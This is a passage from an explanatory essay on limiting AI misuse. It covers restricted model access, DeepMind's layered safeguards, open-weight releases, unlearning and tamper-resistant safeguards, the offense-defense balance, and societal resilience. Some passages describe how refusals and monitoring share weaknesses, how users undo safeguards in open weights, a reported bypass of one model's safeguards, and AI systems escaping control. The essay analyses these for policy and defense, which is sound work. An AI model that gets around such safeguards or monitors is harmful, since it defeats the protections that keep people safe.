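The restriction also didn't last long. In June, less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are a single underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, which has the full safeguards, while vetted security teams and life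 scientists can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

Access to a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had acted because of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company believed this method had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, after the Department of Commerce lifted the controls, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

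Shevlane had hoped that governments would help set the terms of access. In this case a government did, but Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and did not follow a transparent process. The company also said that no developer can currently make safeguards perfect, and argued that if a single narrow weakness justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

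### DeepMind's plan

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several. Shah and colleagues set out a full sequence in their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind. The table lists each step with its main assumption, which is either stated in the plan or follows from how the step works.

| Step | What the developer does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Tests whether the model could cause severe harm without safeguards | The tests represent the real danger, and testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would |
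| Trained refusals | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Harmful requests are recognizable, and users cannot get around the training |
| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious use with automated classifiers, signals inside the model and human review | The developer can see the activity and respond before the harm occurs |
| Access restrictions | Limits dangerous capabilities to vetted users and purposes | Vetting identifies the right people, and they keep their access to themselves |
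| Security of weights | Protects the model from theft, partly by limiting how many people can reach the weights alone | Neither an intruder nor an insider gets a copy |
| Red teaming | Has experts try to defeat the safeguards, with advantages that real attackers lack | Those advantages make up for attackers' greater effort |
| Safety case | Writes a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is low enough | Test results can be translated into an estimate of overall risk |

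The first step, evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities, matters most because a model that wrongly scores below the danger threshold gets none of the later protections. The safety case for a model below the threshold is that it is incapable of severe harm, while the case for a more capable model has to rest on red teaming. Shah and colleagues say red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but concede that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

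Having several safeguards helps less when they share a weakness. Suppose refusals, monitoring and vetting each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same well-disguised requests, one in ten gets through. Refusals and monitoring probably share a weakness, since both depend on recognizing harmful requests.

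### Is safety a property of the model?

Requests from bad actors often contain nothing harmful, which is the central point of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In their main example, phishing, a criminal asks for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she should open the attachment. Thousands of honest emails look the same. This one is an attack because of the attachment, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails.

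Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are ordinary biology questions. None of this requires anyone to defeat a safeguard, so better refusal training wouldn't fix it. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however people use it, such as sexual images of children. For most other misuse, they want the main defenses to be outside the model, such as email filters.

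One reply is that the developer has more information than the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that reviewing accounts is much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests together and sometimes connect them to a known attack. Vetting adds information about who the user is. OpenAI now makes a similar argument in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which says that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access.

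This answers the argument well where misuse leaves a pattern. The Chinese app studio behind the fake dating profiles sent messages that could each have passed for ordinary flirting, but the operation as a whole was plainly deceptive. Monitoring is much less useful against a scammer who needs twenty good emails, and nobody would accept a background check to get help with an email. Monitoring also fails where the developer cannot see the activity. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, or who reach the models through another company's platform. Knowing who someone is does not always reveal what they want, as the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases illustrate.

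The phishing example is also partly outdated, because it assumes that the model writes one email and has no other context. An AI agent that builds the fraudulent website, sends the messages and collects the passwords has most of the context, unless the criminal deliberately keeps parts of the job separate. Refusals should therefore work better against people who delegate a whole crime than against those who want help with one innocent-looking piece.

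*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right. Refusals make sense for requests with few innocent uses, and account monitoring and vetting make sense for those with many innocent uses but high stakes. Neither offers much protection when the output is everyday text that is easy to produce.

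### Open weights

Developers can monitor use and vet users only if they control access to the model, and they give up that control when they release the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the release is permanent, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

Open models also have considerable benefits. A hospital or a law firm can run one without sending confidential data to another company. Users can adapt the model, and the provider can't change or discontinue it. Fable 5's customers lost access overnight in June without any say, but they would have kept their copies if they had been running an open model. Researchers need access to weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's own. Open models also give customers an alternative to a handful of large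 companies.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear in the near future could be dangerous enough for open release to do more harm than good, and that developers should not publish the weights of those models, at least initially. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and they proposed pursuing the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access.

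Opponents of restriction doubt that closed models are much safer. If a criminal can misuse a closed model without defeating any safeguard, as in the phishing example, closing it achieves little. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to compare open and closed models separately for each kind of misuse, based on marginal risk. Others argue that defenders need open models. Hugging Face, a platform that distributes them, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

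The case for restricting a capability is strongest when the capability is rare, the harm would be severe, and monitoring would have a good chance of catching misuse. Advanced hacking meets these conditions, and perhaps some biology does too. Restriction is harder to justify for phishing emails, because almost any model can write them.

US policy has so far favored openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

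In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. It exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that the review is voluntary and applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open models might face it later if their capabilities leapt (Xinhua, 2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*). The framework was still not public in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

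The government's exemption for open models is hard to defend on grounds of misuse. Nobody can correct a mistake after an open model is released, so a review before release is most useful for these models. Including American open models would still have left a large gap, because the strongest open models in recent tests came from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek.

How long closed access can delay misuse depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The newest estimate for hacking comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by the research organization Epoch AI. In October 2026, it put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI found that open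 models lagged by four months on average between January and May 2026.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which may explain the difference.

If open models lag by six to seven months, one as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. This is a rough projection, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Price is unlikely to deter anyone, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

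### Building protection into the weights

If nobody can supervise an open model, the remaining option is to publish one that lacks the dangerous capability and is hard to retrain to gain it. One approach, called unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their unlearning method reduced models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions to close to the level of guessing, with little loss of general ability.

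A model that scores low may still regain the knowledge, because anyone who has its weights can train it further. Later in 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues designed safeguards to survive such training, and reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the safeguards withstood hundreds of training steps. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then re-examined safeguards of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test conditions could make the safeguards fail, and that the original evaluations had overstated their durability. Defenders have to anticipate every way of retraining a model, because an attacker needs only one that works.

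Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has resisted tampering better than earlier methods. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best against knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. The models were also small by current standards, and developers have to filter before training, which makes mistakes expensive to correct.

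Leading open models remain poorly protected. AISI wrote in its July 2026 report that their safeguards had barely hindered its tests, and that users with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Filtering training data is also less promising for hacking than for biology. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws to its general ability to understand and modify complex code, so a developer could not filter out that skill without damaging the model's general coding ability.

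## Can society cope once dangerous capabilities spread?

Restricting access mostly delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. Open models trail the leading closed ones in hacking by roughly half a year, so a capability that a few companies control today may soon be widely available. How much harm follows depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. For example, a tool that finds software flaws makes the world safer only if it helps the companies that fix them more than the thieves who exploit them.

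### Publishing research

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, through their own work or from each other, and whether they can use it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what researchers publish. An original idea mostly helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

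The same questions apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people will look for a fix once they know of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to decide whether to publish by asking what decision they would like the whole field to make. They exclude the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing, since each group could then use the others as its excuse to publish.

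Many AI researchers took their views on openness from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software maker first and tell the public later. One of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 pointed out that the delay before telling the public is often only about a month, while OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 lasted several. Disclosing flaws this way makes sense for software because attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and is installed automatically by many programs.

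Weaknesses outside software are usually harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are even harder to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Trusting a familiar voice is usually sensible, and no software update can change that habit. A detector for artificial voices might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging some of them.

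Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. This does not determine whether research should be published, because they deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science. Their conclusion also covers very different kinds of misuse, and the argument for openness is still fairly good for software flaws but much weaker for fraud.

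### When both sides get better

AI can help both attackers and defenders search for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers tend to benefit at first and defenders later. They compare this to a wall along a border. An invader can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value.

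A simple model illustrates the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use a given flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

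The first four rows of the table apply this formula. The others change one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Attacker finds each flaw | Defender finds each flaw | Defender fixes what it finds | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Always | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | Always | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | Always | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | Always | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 9 times in 10 | 68% |
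| 50% | 90% | Always | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | Always | 99.7% |

The danger is greatest when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding flaws. When both are poor at it, the attacker seldom has anything to use, and when both are excellent, the defender has usually fixed whatever the attacker finds. The danger lasts a long time as both sides improve. Even when each side finds 90% of the flaws, the attacker still has a better than even chance of success, because one flaw that the defender missed is enough.

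Slow patching removes most of the defender's late advantage. If the defender leaves one in ten of the flaws it finds unpatched, the attacker's chance rises from 9.5% to 68%. Unequal access to AI also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first to try to put them in the position shown in the second-to-last row. A small water utility without such tools is closer to the last row.

Two other assumptions could change the result. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help defenders. The model also leaves out new flaws, which programmers add constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think automated searching could favor either side in the short term. In the long run, they expect it to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

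Some kinds of conflict may never reach the stage that favors defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defense as an example, because a ship probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors. If one interceptor in ten misses, and the attacker fires ten times as many missiles and the defender ten times as many interceptors, ten times as many missiles get through.

The model also fits biology poorly. The human body can't be updated like software, so a newly discovered weakness stays open until someone develops, manufactures and distributes a vaccine or treatment. That may take decades for some viruses, and HIV still has no vaccine. Better AI could shorten the work, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

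### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the possibility of a technology for which no adequate defense exists. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

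Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret forever or confiscated all the materials, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

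Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they badly harmed themselves by doing so.

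Bostrom considers four remedies:

- **Restricting technology.** Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself disastrous, but society could delay especially dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.
- **Changing motives.** This helps little if one determined person is enough. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%.
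- **Preventive policing.** States would watch people closely enough to stop almost any attack before it happened.
- **Global governance.** An international authority could stop states from using the technology and make reluctant ones police their own citizens.

He thinks that only the last two, in combination, would protect against most such dangers.

One objection is that very few people have both the wish to cause mass destruction and the means. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If only one person in 10,000 had the necessary skill, and skill were unrelated to motive, fewer than one of those 8,000 would have it on average. If technology put the attack within reach of one person in 100, the number would be 80.

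The objection is therefore reasonable today, while most novices still fail at laboratory work, but it depends on the means of mass destruction staying rare, and whether they will is disputed. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction by small groups easier and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

The more serious objection is that the policing Bostrom describes could produce a tyranny. In his most extreme scenario, everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output, at $140 per person per year.

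Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Even a system that nobody had switched on yet would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before anyone could use it. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

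These replies are not enough. The people who run the system would have the same range of motives as everyone else, and it would give them far more power than any criminal has. Enforcement would also be difficult, because copying an AI model requires no scarce material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although they do depend on such a material.

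Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against them. He suggests starting with partial measures such as vetting laboratory staff, monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters.

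### Building resilience

These measures are part of what researchers call societal resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on AI models will become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

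Once a capability has spread, society can still reduce harm by making harmful use harder or riskier, stopping an attempt from succeeding, or limiting the damage if it succeeds. Against an attack on a power grid, for example, police forces could cooperate across borders to catch the attackers, operators could use AI to find and repair flaws, and hospitals could install backup power.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can prepare. She supports modest delays in releasing open models because they lengthen the buffer. But she opposes trying to keep a given capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely, because as the computing power needed for it falls, governments would have to monitor more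 and more people, with less and less success.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced a related idea called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can also stand for "decentralization" or "differential". The aim is to speed up technologies that protect people from threats such as disease, hacking and false information. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in healthy indoor air.

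Anthropic's policy framework (2026), published in June, gives the most detailed list of projects. It is aimed mainly at the US government and combines obligations for AI companies with public investment in resilience. The table gives examples of what each proposal would build or fund. Bernardi and colleagues give no biological example, so the one in the table is an application of their method.

| Proposal | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
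|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | AI that repairs flaws, backup power, drills for restarting the grid | Screening of DNA orders, air filters, treatments |
| Buterin | More secure cryptocurrency wallets, digital identity checks that protect privacy | Open-source vaccines, healthier indoor air |
| Toner | Training for infrastructure operators, new defensive software, recovery plans | Antivirals that work on many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring |
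| Anthropic | Engineers for poorly funded utilities, reserves of control hardware, faster patching | Detection of unknown pathogens, reusable respirators, cleaner air in hospitals and transit hubs |

The biological measures are the easiest to justify, because most of them would also help in a natural pandemic. A government can buy respirators without first working out how much AI helps terrorists. Many of the cyber measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

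Timing is the biggest problem. Anthropic writes that the most important resilience projects take years, while the buffer for hacking now appears to be about half a year. Preparation therefore has to start before a leading model has the capability, which requires good forecasts and a willingness to spend money on them. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

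### Are defenders keeping up?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding software flaws is getting easier more quickly than fixing them is. Mythos Preview alone found thousands. In its framework, Anthropic warns that the current system can't keep up with the flaws AI is finding, and it wants the US cybersecurity agency and its partners to be able to process 10 to 100 times as many reports, each in under seven days. These figures are planning targets, not measurements, and Anthropic sells tools that defenders might use. Still, the warning bears on a key assumption of the model discussed earlier, that defenders fix the flaws they find.

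Patching faster also carries risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its protective software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The failure involved neither an attacker nor AI, but if AI forces operators to install updates more often and with less testing, such failures could become more common.

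One outage is weak evidence of a general trend, but operators do face a dilemma. Installing a patch without testing it may bring down the system, while spending a month on testing leaves the system exposed to attack. For a hospital, a failed update could do as much damage as an attack. Anthropic proposes compulsory patching schedules adapted to each industry, and funding for AI tools that write and check patches. If those tools work well, they could ease the dilemma by reducing the time needed for testing.

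Defenses outside software are harder to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. A World Internet Conference review assessed how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI as of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and that there were clear gaps in emergency response. Poor reporting weakens every other defense because hospitals, for example, can learn from an attack on another hospital only if they hear about it.
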